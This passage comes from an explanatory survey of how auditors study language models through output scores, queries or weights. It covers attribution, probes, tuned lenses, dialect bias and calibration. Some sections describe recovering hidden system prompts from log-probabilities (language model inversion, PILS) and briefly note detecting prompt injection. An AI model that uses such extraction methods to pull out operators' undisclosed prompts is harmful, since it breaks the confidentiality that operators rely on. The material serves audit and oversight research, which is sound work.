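Most practical methods sample combinations of input parts and assume that the model's behaviour is simple. LIME uses thousands of altered prompts by default, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues cut to a fixed multiple of the number of parts, such as ten times. *ContextCite* (2024) gives an example with 98 sentences and only 32 altered prompts. So few can be enough because a handful of sentences often explains a statement, so the method looks for a formula in which most weights are zero. It fits log-odds instead of probabilities because a sum of effects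 can easily go above 1 or below 0. SPEX can handle about 1,000 parts but takes tens of thousands of queries. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) reports needing about a tenth as many by first fitting decision trees to the model's responses.

Without scores, an auditor has to estimate each probability by sampling answers. Telling a probability of 95% from one of 96%, with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, takes about 5,300 sampled answers from each of the two prompts. Testing all 256 combinations of eight parts this way would take about 1.4 million samples, whereas an auditor with scores would need only 256 of them. Large effects need far fewer samples, and a few dozen are enough to tell 73% from 95%.

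An auditor with text-only access can also measure how much the wording of the answer changes. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared several such measures with log-probabilities. Attributions based on log-probabilities held up best across different tests, so the researchers recommend them wherever available. But 88 machine-learning practitioners judged a text-similarity measure called BERTScore to be more faithful. The researchers conclude that auditors with text-only access may sometimes lose nothing, but this conclusion rests on how convincing the explanations looked. The experiments also used fairly small models, with at most 20 billion parameters.

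Simple occlusion did surprisingly well in the same study. The researchers removed the parts that each method ranked highest, up to 20% of the text, and measured how far the score of the original answer fell. On five combinations of model and dataset, occlusion achieved 86% to 98% of the best method's result, so it is a reasonable starting point for an auditor with a small budget.

### Prompts unlike anything the model has seen

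Deleting words often leaves text that nobody would write. If the score then drops, the deleted words may have mattered, or the model may handle broken text badly.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured how much judgements about an explanation depend on whether the other words are deleted or replaced. They kept only the 20% of tokens that the explanation ranked highest, deleted or replaced the rest, and checked how much of the model's original prediction remained. They then did the same with 50 random token sets of the same size. In their example, the model classifies "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive, and the explanation picks out "gorgeous" and "seductive". With the other words deleted, these two preserve 79% of the prediction and beat 92% of the random sets. With the other words replaced by words from other reviews, they preserve only 39% and beat 68%.

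The deletion and replacement tests differed most for a Llama 3.2 model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Its explanation beat 86.4% of random sets under deletion, a good result, but only 42.6% under replacement, which is worse than chance. On long film reviews, explanations mostly scored better under replacement. Basu and Chakraborty recommend using both tests and treating any gap between them as uncertainty. They also found no correlation between how well an explanation did on these tests and how closely it matched the words that people had marked as important. This is a good reason to discount the practitioners' preference for BERTScore.

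Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid deletion by averaging over all the tokens that could have stood in the same place:

$$A_\mu = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_{t} P(r \mid p_{\mu \to t})\, B(t)}$$

The numerator is the probability of response r given the actual prompt p. The denominator averages the response's probability over prompts in which token t replaces the one at position μ, weighted by B(t), the probability the model assigns to t in that position given the rest of the prompt. If a response has probability 0.6 with the actual word and 0.2 with the only plausible alternative, and the model assigns both words equal probability, the denominator is 0.4 and the attribution is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

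A negative value for part of a prompt means that the response would have been more likely with other words there. In one case, a small Llama model gave a muddled answer to a prompt that introduced a text with the word "Passage", and the second half of that word had a negative value. When the researchers replaced "Passage" with "Sentence", which the model scored higher, the answer became coherent.

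The method needs only log-probabilities, but it needs them for supplied text and for every token in the vocabulary at every position. It performed better than or close to five established methods in most cases, but the test covered only seven prompts and six models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, which is too small to settle which method is best.

### What gradients would add

An auditor with the weights can compute how the score responds to a tiny change in each part of the input. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes the simplest such method, input times gradient, as a first-order approximation, meaning it extends the slope at the actual input in a straight line.

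In the insurance example, let a and b run smoothly from 0 (part absent) to 1 (part present), and let the log-odds be a + 2ab, which matches all four rows of the table. With both parts present, the slopes are 1 + 2b = 3 for a and 2a = 2 for b, the same shares that occlusion gets from queries. Integrated gradients instead average the slopes along the straight line from the empty input to the full one, which gives 2 for a and 1 for b, the same as the Shapley values.

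One backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all parts at once, which saves a lot of computation on long prompts. The shares match so neatly only because the formula is simple. If the log-odds reached 3 when a was 0.5 and then stayed flat, the slope at a = 1 would be zero, even though removing A would lower the log-odds by 3. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) faults gradients because local sensitivity does not match the changes people care about, and deletion because the model was never trained on inputs with parts removed. The paper's condition for a valid test is that training included the altered inputs, which only the developer can arrange.

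Gradients are not automatically more trustworthy than queries. Basu and Chakraborty tested gradients and attention weights, which show how strongly a model links tokens, on 28 English model-task pairs, for a total of 56 explanations. When tested by deletion, 18 of the 56 did worse than random tokens. Gradients produced 14 of those 18, often picking out words such as "a" at the start of a sentence. Both kinds of explanation need access that commercial APIs don't give, as *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) points out. Their main advantage for ranking the parts of an input is speed. They can also assign shares of the credit for an answer to neurons and other internal parts, which queries can't do.

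### Which evidence did an agent rely on?

Liao and colleagues, whose audit of AI agents introduced supplied-text scoring earlier, ran the most thorough of these attribution experiments on language models. They divided each agent's context into eight pieces of evidence, such as the user's request, a directory entry or an old note. They then scored each correct tool choice or argument under all 256 combinations of these pieces. Doing this for 1,350 answers on four open-weight models took 1,382,400 scores.

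Removing parts of an input in combination can reveal an influence that removing one part alone might miss. In one case, a customer authorised two bags, but an outdated preference in the context specified four. A small Qwen model answered "two" with the full context, "four" when the researchers removed the current authorisation, and "two" again when they also removed the outdated preference. Removing only the outdated preference from the full prompt would probably not have changed the answer, so an auditor who looked only at the generated text could easily have missed its influence. This pattern occurred in 2.4% of comparisons, in prompts that the researchers had deliberately filled with conflicting evidence.

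Counting only single pieces of evidence also understated the influence of unauthorised evidence that competed with the right answer. This evidence accounted for 14.9% of the measured influence when the researchers counted single pieces, and 34.5% when they counted combinations of up to three.

The scores predicted behaviour fairly well. The researchers removed one valid piece of evidence, then compared the agent's actions with and without the unauthorised competitors. The actions differed in 24.6% of cases. A measure based on Shapley interactions predicted these cases with an AUC of 0.813, compared with 0.849 for the plain change in score and 0.868 for the two combined. The Shapley measure helped to locate the influence but added little to the prediction.

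Three of the researchers' checks limit what the combinations prove.

- Unauthorised competitors had 2.7 percentage points more influence than shuffled labels would give when averaged over incomplete prompts, but slightly less than shuffled labels near the complete prompt. Shapley values average over many prompts that the agent would never receive.
- Compared with other evidence that played the same competing role, unauthorised evidence had less influence. The combinations therefore do not show that the lack of authorisation caused the effect. The experiments that changed only the source label are better evidence on that point.
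- Replacing missing evidence with a placeholder instead of deleting it barely changed the average result (35.3% against 35.8%), but it moved individual results by 7.4 percentage points on average. Conclusions about many cases are safer than explanations of a single one.

For longer contexts, the researchers scored only some of the combinations to find the eight most relevant pieces of evidence. With 16 pieces, this kept 87.8% of the unauthorised competitors. An agent that has worked for hours may have thousands of pieces in its context, and nobody has shown that the method works at that scale.

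The closed APIs allowed only a weaker measurement. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o whether the context supported a proposed answer, and compared the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token. Removing unauthorised competitors should have shifted this difference more in cases where the open models had relied on them heavily. For GPT-4o-mini, the shift was 3.69 in those cases and 2.98 in the others. For GPT-4o, the shifts were almost equal, at 1.41 and 1.45. The two models may rely on different evidence from the open ones, or the question may be a poor substitute for scoring the answer itself.

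### Queries against weights on clinical models

To find out whether an auditor would learn more from the weights, researchers need models whose workings they already know. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, trained small neural networks on simulated patients to predict death after a brain haemorrhage. They planted a relationship in most of the networks, such as a risk that rises only when two invented laboratory values are both high. GPT-6 Astra then had to describe what each network computed, using a tool that let it run calculations with either the weights and a prediction function or the prediction function alone.

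Liu and Yang tried both kinds of access on networks of 3,457 and 38,401 weights. Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 12 runs with the weights and in all 12 without them. Its estimates of the relationship's strength were between 97% and 108% of the true value with the weights, and between 97% and 110% without. When Astra had the weights in the prompt but no calculation tool, it found the two-value relationship in the 3,457-weight network in only one of three runs under the default instruction.

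Another network was trained on biased records that left out many deaths among women farmers over 65. Astra identified this group in all three runs with the weights and all three without. On an unbiased control network, it raised one false alarm with the weights and none without. A short script that used only predictions also found the affected group in under a second, although it put the age limit at 70. Liu and Yang knew what kind of group to look for when they wrote the script.

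In a second study the same month, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) used models trained on real data from a large stroke trial. They planted one flaw in each of 24 models: a group with underestimated risk, a risk factor with its effect reversed, or a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary value. They mixed these with eight clean models and had Astra audit each model three times using only queries.

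Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs and listed it first in 68 of those. All three misses were on the model with the weakest reversed effect. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the sample is effectively 24 cases, and the 95% confidence interval is 80% to 99%. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for this task found all 24 flaws. The script had the advantage of a list of established risk factors, though Astra's prompt also named the three kinds of problem to look for.

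Astra reported many other problems. A program could check 1,089 of its reports against the models, and 655 (60%) failed the test the researchers had set in advance.

| Why the report failed | Reports |
|---|---|
| Present in the model, but below the size threshold | 412 |
| True for some patients, but not on average | 79 |
| Not found in the model | 164 |

Most of the failed reports described real but small features, such as the many little steps in models built from decision trees. Still, 15% of all checkable reports described something that the researchers could not find. Astra also reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on clean models. An auditor can use such a system to suggest problems, but should test each suggestion with further queries before accusing anyone. The second study provides little evidence about whether access to weights helps, because Liu and Yang provided them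 for only two networks, both clean. With the weights, Astra's descriptions accounted for 95.1% of the variation in those networks' predictions, compared with 94.7% without them.

These results apply only partly to language models. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model that Liao and colleagues audited has about 1.8 million times as many weights as the largest network in the first study. The stroke models have 25 inputs, 21 of which are yes-or-no facts with at most about 2 million combinations, whereas a 500-token prompt with a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible versions. An auditor can change a patient's age without changing any other field, but changing one word in a prompt can alter the meaning of all the others. The clinical models also returned exact log-odds for every query, so the studies support auditing with access to scores, not with access to text alone.

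### Different networks, same answers

Even unlimited queries would not reveal exactly which weights a network has, because networks with different weights can compute exactly the same function. In the networks from the first study, each internal unit applies the tanh function, for which tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). A unit that contributes 3·tanh(2x) therefore gives the same output if both weights change sign, making it −3·tanh(−2x). Reordering the units doesn't change the output either. Liu and Yang reordered the units of two small networks and flipped the signs of the weights for half the units. Every weight changed, but the predictions stayed the same.

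Those rearranged networks still work in essentially the same way, but other pairs of networks differ more. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to write the weights of a network that checks radiotherapy requests against four rules. It wrote two, and both decided correctly on all 190,778 test requests. One rule depended on the smaller of two quantities, which the two networks calculated in different ways. This is possible because the smaller of a and b equals both a − max(0, a − b) and b − max(0, b − a).

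An auditor can tell two mechanisms apart only by finding a prompt for which they give different scores. For example, an agent that ignores an untrusted address may have recognised the source as untrusted, or it may simply prefer whichever address comes first. Swapping the order of the addresses would help to decide between these explanations. If two mechanisms give the same scores for every prompt, no query can distinguish them. Attribution by query can show how much an input matters, but not which internal process makes it matter. Liao and colleagues likewise state that their results do not establish a unique internal reasoning path.

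The difference can matter in practice once someone trains the model further. For example, two tiny networks that multiply their input by two weights in turn, 1 and 6 in one and 2 and 3 in the other, both compute 6x. A small step of ordinary gradient training on the same example changes the product in proportion to the sum of the squared weights, which is 37 in the first network and 13 in the second. The first network's behaviour therefore changes nearly three times as much, and an auditor could not have predicted this from any queries made before the training.

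Repairing a model also requires its weights. Nusrat and Nusrat let Claude test flawed networks with at most 150 queries each. Claude found all four hidden rules and the shifted threshold in two to three minutes per network, faster than by reading the weights. With the weights, it could also correct such flaws, typically by changing three of the 433 parameters, and name the units responsible. Nusrat and Nusrat did not switch those units off to confirm the explanations, so the account of the mechanism remained untested even with full access.

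## How much of a model's internal state shows in its scores?

A model that answers "yes" when asked whether a photograph contains a dog may also hold information about the dog's colour, the weather and a person in the background. The scores contain some of this information, which is missing from the one-word answer. How much they contain depends mainly on how many scores the auditor gets.

### Probes

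After each layer, a transformer has a list of numbers for every token position, called a hidden state. Researchers often study hidden states with probes. A probe is a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to read one property of the input from a vector. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes

$$P(\text{property}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot v + b)}}$$

where v is the vector, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. With v = (0.5, 2), w = (2, 1) and b = −1, the sum w · v + b is 2 and the probability is 0.88. The researcher then tests the probe on new examples and compares its accuracy with guessing. A list of output scores is also a vector, so an auditor can probe it in the same way without seeing inside the model.

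A successful probe shows that the vector contains the information, but not that the model uses it. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that information can be left over from earlier processing, and later steps may never use it. The probe may also have learned something other than what its designer intended. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe that seems to detect grammatical categories but may only recognise individual words. A failed probe doesn't show that the information is missing, because it may be there in a form too complicated for a simple probe to detect.

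### What the last step keeps

The final matrix multiplication loses almost nothing if the auditor can see enough scores. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, prove this with the same fact that reveals a model's width. For any two tokens i and j,

$$\log p_i - \log p_j = (W_i - W_j) \cdot g$$

where g is the final internal vector and W_i is token i's row of the final matrix. In the toy model with W = (2, 1, 0), the first and third log-probabilities differ by 2, so 2g = 2 and g = 1. A model with a hidden dimension of 4,096 needs 4,096 such differences, which take 4,097 scores. An auditor who doesn't know W still gets g up to a fixed linear transformation. A linear probe can learn to undo that transformation, so it should work about as well on the scores as on g, apart from rounding errors.

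Choosing a single token can lose far more. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) describes a model that has to report a hidden bit, 0 or 1. The model always gives answer 0 a logit of 0. It gives answer 1 a logit of −2 when the bit is 0 and −1 when the bit is 1. Its top answer is therefore always 0, but the probability of answer 1 is 12% when the bit is 0 and 27% when it is 1, so the scores reveal the bit perfectly. If a probe finds the right answer inside a model that gave the wrong one, the scores may also reveal it.

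Another test compared the final vector of Pythia-1.4B with its logits. The model read a list of six entities, each paired with a task, then some distracting text, and had to recall one entity's task. At the end of pretraining, it was wrong on 193 test questions. A decoder trained on the final vector found the right task for 14.0% of these questions, and one trained only on the logits of the 25 possible tasks found it for 18.1%. The vector had no detectable advantage. The test was weak, though, because picking one of the six listed tasks at random would be right 16.7% of the time, and each decoder had only 20 training examples per task.

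### Reading a prediction before the last layer

Researchers with the weights can also turn earlier hidden states into scores. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, skips the remaining layers and applies the model's final steps directly. The tuned lens, from Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, first applies a correction that it learns for each layer:

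$$\text{logit lens: } W\,\text{norm}(u_k) \qquad \text{tuned lens: } W\,\text{norm}(A_k u_k + b_k)$$

Here u_k is the hidden state after layer k, and norm is the model's usual rescaling step. The matrix A_k and the vector b_k are trained to bring the lens's predictions as close as possible to the model's final ones. The lens needs this correction because layers may represent the same information differently. For example, if a middle layer of the toy model stores every value at half its final size, then, ignoring the rescaling, the logit lens gives the first token a probability of 0.506 instead of 0.665. The tuned lens learns to double the values.

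The difference can be large in real models. In two open models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens's top prediction in more than half the layers was often the last token the model had read. The tuned lens was more accurate and less biased. The sequence of its predictions from layer to layer also helped to detect, often with near-perfect accuracy, prompt injection attacks, which hide instructions in a model's input. However, *LatentLens* (2026) found that for the parts of a hidden state that represent an image, the tuned lens did slightly better than the logit lens with one pair of language and vision models and worse with three.

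The newer Jacobian lens instead uses derivatives to estimate how changing a hidden state would alter the model's words. According to *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), this lens also ends by applying the model's final matrix. All three lenses require access to the model's weights because they start from intermediate hidden states that an API never returns.

### Apple's comparison of scores and hidden states

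*What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues at Apple, 2026) measured how much information remains at each stage in three open vision-language models, which take images and text as input: Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama-3.2-11B and LLaVA-7B. The images were 2,400 computer-generated scenes, each with three to ten simple objects, and a set of everyday photographs. The researchers asked each model whether a particular object was in the image and told it to reply in one word. They also added blur or random noise to some images, which often changed the answer from "yes" to "no".

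They then trained probes on the hidden states, the tuned-lens trajectories and the final logits for the first word of the reply. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B. The first three columns of numbers come from the generated scenes and the last from the photographs.

| What the probe reads | Type of noise | Size of the queried object | Average error in counting other objects | Whether an unmentioned person is present |
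|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing) | 33% | 50% | 2.00 | 50% |
| Logits of "Yes" and "No" | 37% | 56% | 1.78 | 50% |
| Simulated top-20 API | 83% | 67% | 1.55 | 58% |
| About 70 logits | 98% | 81% | 1.27 | 73% |
| Roughly 500 logits | 100% | 87% | 0.84 | 92% |
| Tuned-lens trajectory of two tokens | 100% | 81% | 1.13 | 75% |
| Best hidden state | 100% | 89% | 0.60 | 94% |

On most of these properties, the probe did nearly as well with about 500 logits as with the best hidden state. It did about as well with 70 or so logits as with the two-token trajectory, which contains the same number of values but requires weight access. In this experiment, then, an auditor who can get several hundred scores loses surprisingly little by not having access to the weights.

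Real APIs return less information than the rows with 70 and 500 logits contain. Those rows use exact values for a fixed set of tokens, the ones that scored highest anywhere in the training examples. An API returns only the top 20 tokens for each reply, and these change from image to image. To simulate this, Fedzechkina and colleagues replaced each missing value with the lowest visible one, the same upper bound that logprob tracking uses. The probe's accuracy at detecting an unmentioned person fell sharply, to at most 62% across the three models, compared with at least 93% from the hidden states. The researchers describe final logits as almost as vulnerable as the full internals, but that description fits the results for the larger sets of logits much better than those for the simulated API.

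Probes on the logits for "Yes" and "No" identified the type of noise in the generated scenes only 37% to 51% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The two logits therefore contain less information than the paper suggests when it says they predict the level and type of noise with high accuracy.

Some of the apparent leakage came from the question itself. A probe could identify the queried object's shape almost perfectly from 70 logits, but the question always named the shape, so an auditor would learn nothing new. Fedzechkina and colleagues found better evidence of leakage. Probes could predict the object's colour, material and size above chance even when the question didn't mention them, though less accurately than when it did.

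Probing scores takes fairly few queries. In a test on two properties, about 100 queries were enough to beat guessing, even with only the top 20 scores, and accuracy began to level off at around 5,000 queries. The researchers add that someone without scores could recover the same information by repeated sampling. This is true in principle, but much of the information is in the scores of unlikely tokens, which take a great many samples to estimate.

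### Recovering a hidden prompt

Scores can also reveal text the user never sees, such as a system prompt. An auditor might want to recover the prompt to check for undisclosed instructions, like those behind Grok's altered behaviour on X in 2025.

Morris, Zhao and colleagues showed in *Language Model Inversion* (2023) that a single list of next-token probabilities can be enough to reconstruct a prompt. They trained a second language model, called an inverter, on more than two million pairs of prompts and probability lists. It recovered 27% of new prompts exactly from the open model Llama 2 7B, and 23% from the chat version. An inverter given only generated text recovered none exactly. The probability-based inverter often got the structure of a prompt right but the names wrong, such as replacing *Of Mice and Men* with *The Catcher in the Rye*.

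Recovering information about earlier text from a model's scores required nearly the whole probability list. In one experiment, replacing one word of a Wikipedia article with a synonym affected the likely next tokens less as the text went on, but small differences remained among the unlikely ones. A top-20 list omits most of that information.

PILS, a method Nazir and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses scores from several generation steps because later words often reveal more about the prompt. In one example, the model was asked about a time it had felt afraid, and the inverter guessed "scared" until the model produced the word "fear". PILS also needs fewer scores per step. About 4,100 scores determine the final vector of Llama 2 7B, so the inverter can use a compressed version of each list without losing information.

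| Method, tested on Llama 2 Chat | What it needs | Instructions recovered exactly | Code prompts | Conversation prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output-to-prompt, 2024 | Text | 21.1% | 16.9% | 1.2% |
| Language model inversion, 2023 | All scores at one step | 23.4% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| PILS, 2025 | About 4,200 scores at each of 64 steps | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

Scores from one step were hardly better than text for recovering ordinary instructions, and worse for code. The large gain came from combining scores from many steps. With the same number of steps, PILS recovered 45% of instructions exactly from Llama 2 Chat, but only 33% from the newer Llama 3 Instruct.

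System prompts were much harder to recover than ordinary instructions. Nazir and colleagues measured word overlap between the true and recovered prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Ordinary instructions scored 89, while two collections of system prompts scored 38 and 34. Further training on 50 examples from each collection raised the system prompt scores to 51 and 44. An auditor could probably learn a system prompt's topic this way, but could not rely on the recovered wording.

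Inversion also requires extensive access. If an API returns the top 20 scores and its logit bias affects them, each request reveals the scores of 19 new tokens, so inverting one prompt over 64 steps would take about 14,000 requests. Collecting the training data would take about 14 billion requests for two million prompts with 32 steps each. An auditor would therefore have to train the inverter on an open model and hope that it worked on the closed one. When Nazir and colleagues moved an inverter from Llama 2 to Mistral 7B, the overlap on ordinary instructions was only 38, compared with 61 for the text-only method.

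Newer text-only methods may reduce the advantage of scores. *PTP* (2026) trains a model to predict text backwards, so that it can reconstruct a prompt from the response, and reports better reconstructions than earlier work. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) used much fuller access, the hidden states of GPT-2 Small, to recover 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error.

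### Structure across many prompts

The low-rank pattern that Golowich and colleagues found across longer texts suggests another way to study a model's state from outside. The final layer limits the scores for one token, but that limit alone doesn't imply the pattern. Suppose a model has a width of 1, so its final vector is a single number, and an auditor follows each of three prompts with the same continuation, A. The final numbers are 1, 2 and 3. With another continuation, B, they might be 2, 4 and 6. The results for A then predict those for B, and the combined table of scores has a rank of 1. But the final layer also allows B to give 2, 0 and 5, which the results for A don't predict, and the rank is then 2. A low rank across many continuations means a fairly short list of numbers can summarise how a prompt will affect whatever text follows it.

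In real models, the rank is only approximately low. The singular values decline gradually, without the sharp drop that reveals a model's width. For the open model OLMo-7b, the i-th singular value was roughly proportional to i^−0.54. When the exponent is above 0.5, a fixed rank can achieve a given accuracy however large the table becomes, whereas below 0.5 the required rank grows with the table. An untrained version of OLMo-1b had an exponent of only 0.37, so training creates the low-rank structure. But 0.54 is barely above the threshold, so the fixed rank may be very large.

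If the rank were exactly d, the model would be equivalent to a much simpler machine with a state of d numbers:

$$x_t = A_{y_t} x_{t-1}, \qquad z_{t+1} = B x_t$$

Each new token y_t selects a matrix A that updates the state x, and another matrix B turns the state into the next logits z. The matrices may also vary by position. Golowich and colleagues later proved that an algorithm can learn a close imitation of a model from its full scores, and their proof relies on an approximate version of this equivalence. The algorithm learns a machine of this kind, which could predict the original model's answers without sharing its layers, attention or hidden states.

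An auditor could use a model's scores to map how it treats different prompts. Golowich and colleagues found that prompts with similar rows of scores usually had similar meanings, and they suggest that future work look for concepts in the space of these rows. But different models had similar relationships between prompts, and the pattern also appeared in Mamba, which is not a transformer. Much of the map may therefore describe language in general rather than how the audited model works.

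### Where the information is, and whether it matters

An auditor with the weights can find where in the network the information is. In Apple's experiments, probes on hidden states did best at intermediate layers. The tuned lens showed that noisier images made the predicted answer switch between "yes" and "no" more often from layer to layer. Two models could have identical final scores after very different sequences of intermediate predictions.

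Testing whether information has a causal role requires changing it inside the model. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this for 271 questions that the fully pretrained Pythia-1.4B had answered incorrectly. They shifted a hidden state in the direction the probe associated with its own answer, then ran the remaining layers. This corrected 174 of the errors, while a random shift of the same size corrected 21. The direction can affect the answer, but the researchers caution that the unmodified model may not use it.

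An auditor who has only a model's scores can experiment only by changing the input. If a probe can read an applicant's sex from the scores of a loan-assessment model, that information has reached the output, but it may not affect the decision. Fedzechkina and colleagues found this kind of information in their models' scores, including properties that did not in practice change the probability of "yes" or "no". To look for discrimination, the auditor should change the applicant's sex in the application and score the decision again.

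## Do scores measure how a model will behave?

An auditor can test a model's behaviour by changing one fact about an applicant and scoring the decision again. Scores make such tests more sensitive, letting the auditor detect differences between groups that rarely change the written answer, see how confident the model is, and estimate how likely it is to produce an output nobody has yet seen from it. But a score describes only the next token after one exact text, so it may be a poor guide to how the model behaves in use.

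### Small differences between groups

The best-known bias audit that uses probabilities is *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), which tested models that are no longer current. The researchers took 2,019 tweets in African American English and their translations into standard American English, put each version into prompts such as "a person who says … tends to be", and recorded the probabilities of various adjectives as the next word. Because the two versions mean the same thing, a consistent difference in these probabilities suggests that the dialect caused it.

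Suppose the word "lazy" has a probability of 0.4% after one version of a prompt and 0.2% after the other. An auditor with access to scores can find this difference with two requests, but an auditor with only text would need about 12,000 answers to each version for an 80% chance of detecting it.

Hofmann and colleagues found that 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, associated African American English with adjectives such as "lazy", "stupid" and "dirty". When asked explicitly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive adjectives as their strongest associations. In fictional trials where a tweet by the defendant was the only evidence, the models favoured conviction in 68.7% of cases for African American English and 62.1% for standard English. In murder cases, they favoured death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.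 Auditors could probably have found the gap in convictions without scores, by collecting about 800 written verdicts per dialect. Scores mattered more for the adjectives, but OpenAI's API restricted them so much that the researchers had to modify the method for some of the GPT-4 experiments.

Later studies found similar bias in newer models, though not all of them used scores. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rated dialect and standard English versions of the same tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The written ratings favoured standard English, mostly by small or moderate amounts. When a model saw both versions side by side, the gap usually grew, by 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3. Scores revealed differences in confidence even where the ratings were the same, but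 some of these differences went against the stereotype. The increase in bias came from changing the question, which an auditor can do without access to scores.

The broadest follow-up relies entirely on scores. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten open-weight models on 260 sentences in four varieties of English, with the speaker as a prospective tenant, neighbour or roommate. For each adjective they computed

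$$q = \text{score}(\text{adjective} \mid \text{dialect}) - \text{score}(\text{adjective} \mid \text{standard English})$$

where the score is the adjective's log-probability, adjusted for its length in tokens. A q of 0.18 means that the adjective is about 20% more likely.

An unfamiliar dialect can make all adjectives more likely, good and bad. For example, the models rated both "loud" (q = 0.35) and "quiet" (0.33) as more likely for a roommate who speaks Nigerian Pidgin. The table therefore shows the average q for negative adjectives minus the average for positive ones. A number above zero means that the models treated the dialect worse than standard American English.

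| Dialect | Tenant | Neighbour | Roommate |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Nigerian Standard English | −0.23 | −0.22 | −0.20 |

The bias against African American English remains after this check, while most of the apparent bias against Nigerian Pidgin disappears. Abdullah and Orji conclude that the models also penalise speakers of Nigerian Standard English as neighbours and roommates. But they average over all adjectives, so a fall in negative adjectives counts as a penalty. Separating positive from negative adjectives reverses the conclusion. A language model also wrote the Nigerian versions of the sentences, which may have made the Nigerian Standard English ones unusually easy for other models to predict.

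Even meaningless changes move scores. When the researchers replaced the dialect sentences with statements that a person likes red or likes blue, the adjectives' scores shifted only modestly less than they had for dialect. With 582,400 scores, almost any difference is statistically significant, so an auditor needs a baseline like this before calling a shift bias. The auditor also has to choose the right words to change. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, a 2026 paper, found that changing explicit gender words in credit applications missed bias that masculine and feminine names revealed.

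### Is the model as confident as it should be?

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Among statements to which it gives an 80% probability of being true, 80% should be true. If only 60% are, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. The calibration error averages such gaps:

$$\text{error} = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\Pr(Y = 1 \mid S) - S\bigr|$$

where S is the model's probability for "true", and Y is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Good calibration doesn't imply knowledge. A model that gives every statement a probability of 50% is perfectly calibrated on a test where half the statements are true.

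Measuring this normally requires scores, but Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, showed in September 2026 how to do it from text, with one request per question. The interface must accept a logit bias and let the auditor make the model always output its top token. The model answers A for true or B for false, and a large equal bias on both tokens rules out everything else. To learn whether S is at least t, the auditor adds a further bias to A:

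$$b_t = -\log\frac{t}{1-t}$$

If A's logit is 1.5 above B's, S is 0.82. For a threshold of 0.7, the extra bias is −0.85, so the model still answers A. For a threshold of 0.9, it is −2.20, so the model answers B. Each answer shows only whether S is above or below the threshold.

One such answer per question is enough because the auditor can give different thresholds to different random groups of questions. Suppose that in a group of 1,000 statements, 400 have an S of at least 0.8, and 300 of those are true. In another group of 1,000, 250 have an S of at least 0.9, and 200 of those are true. Subtracting the second group's counts from the first's suggests that about 150 statements per 1,000 have an S between 0.8 and 0.9, and about 100 of them are true. The model is therefore right about 67% of the time in this interval, when it should be right about 85% of the time. The auditor repeats this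 for every interval and adds up the gaps, weighting each by the number of statements in its interval.

Plaud and colleagues tried this on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and two question sets. Among methods that used one request per question, theirs was the most accurate in six of eight cases. Recovering each logit by repeated bias queries took four or five requests per question to match that accuracy. But according to the researchers' error bounds, halving the typical error of their method takes about 32 times as many questions, compared with 8 times when the auditor can see the scores.

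The probabilities can also depend on how the answers are labeled. When the researchers swapped the labels so that B meant true, the probability of the same answer changed by an average of 23 percentage points for Mistral and 20 for Llama, but only 4 for Gemma. They assigned the labels at random to average this out. An auditor who always used A for true would partly measure the model's bias toward the letter A. Some flagship models lack the settings that the method needs.

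### Forecasting outputs too rare to sample

A company may test a model on a thousand prompts and then deploy it to answer billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the small test to estimate how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set is to produce a harmful behaviour. For each prompt, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds with that behaviour. Nearly all these probabilities are tiny, but the largest grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases.

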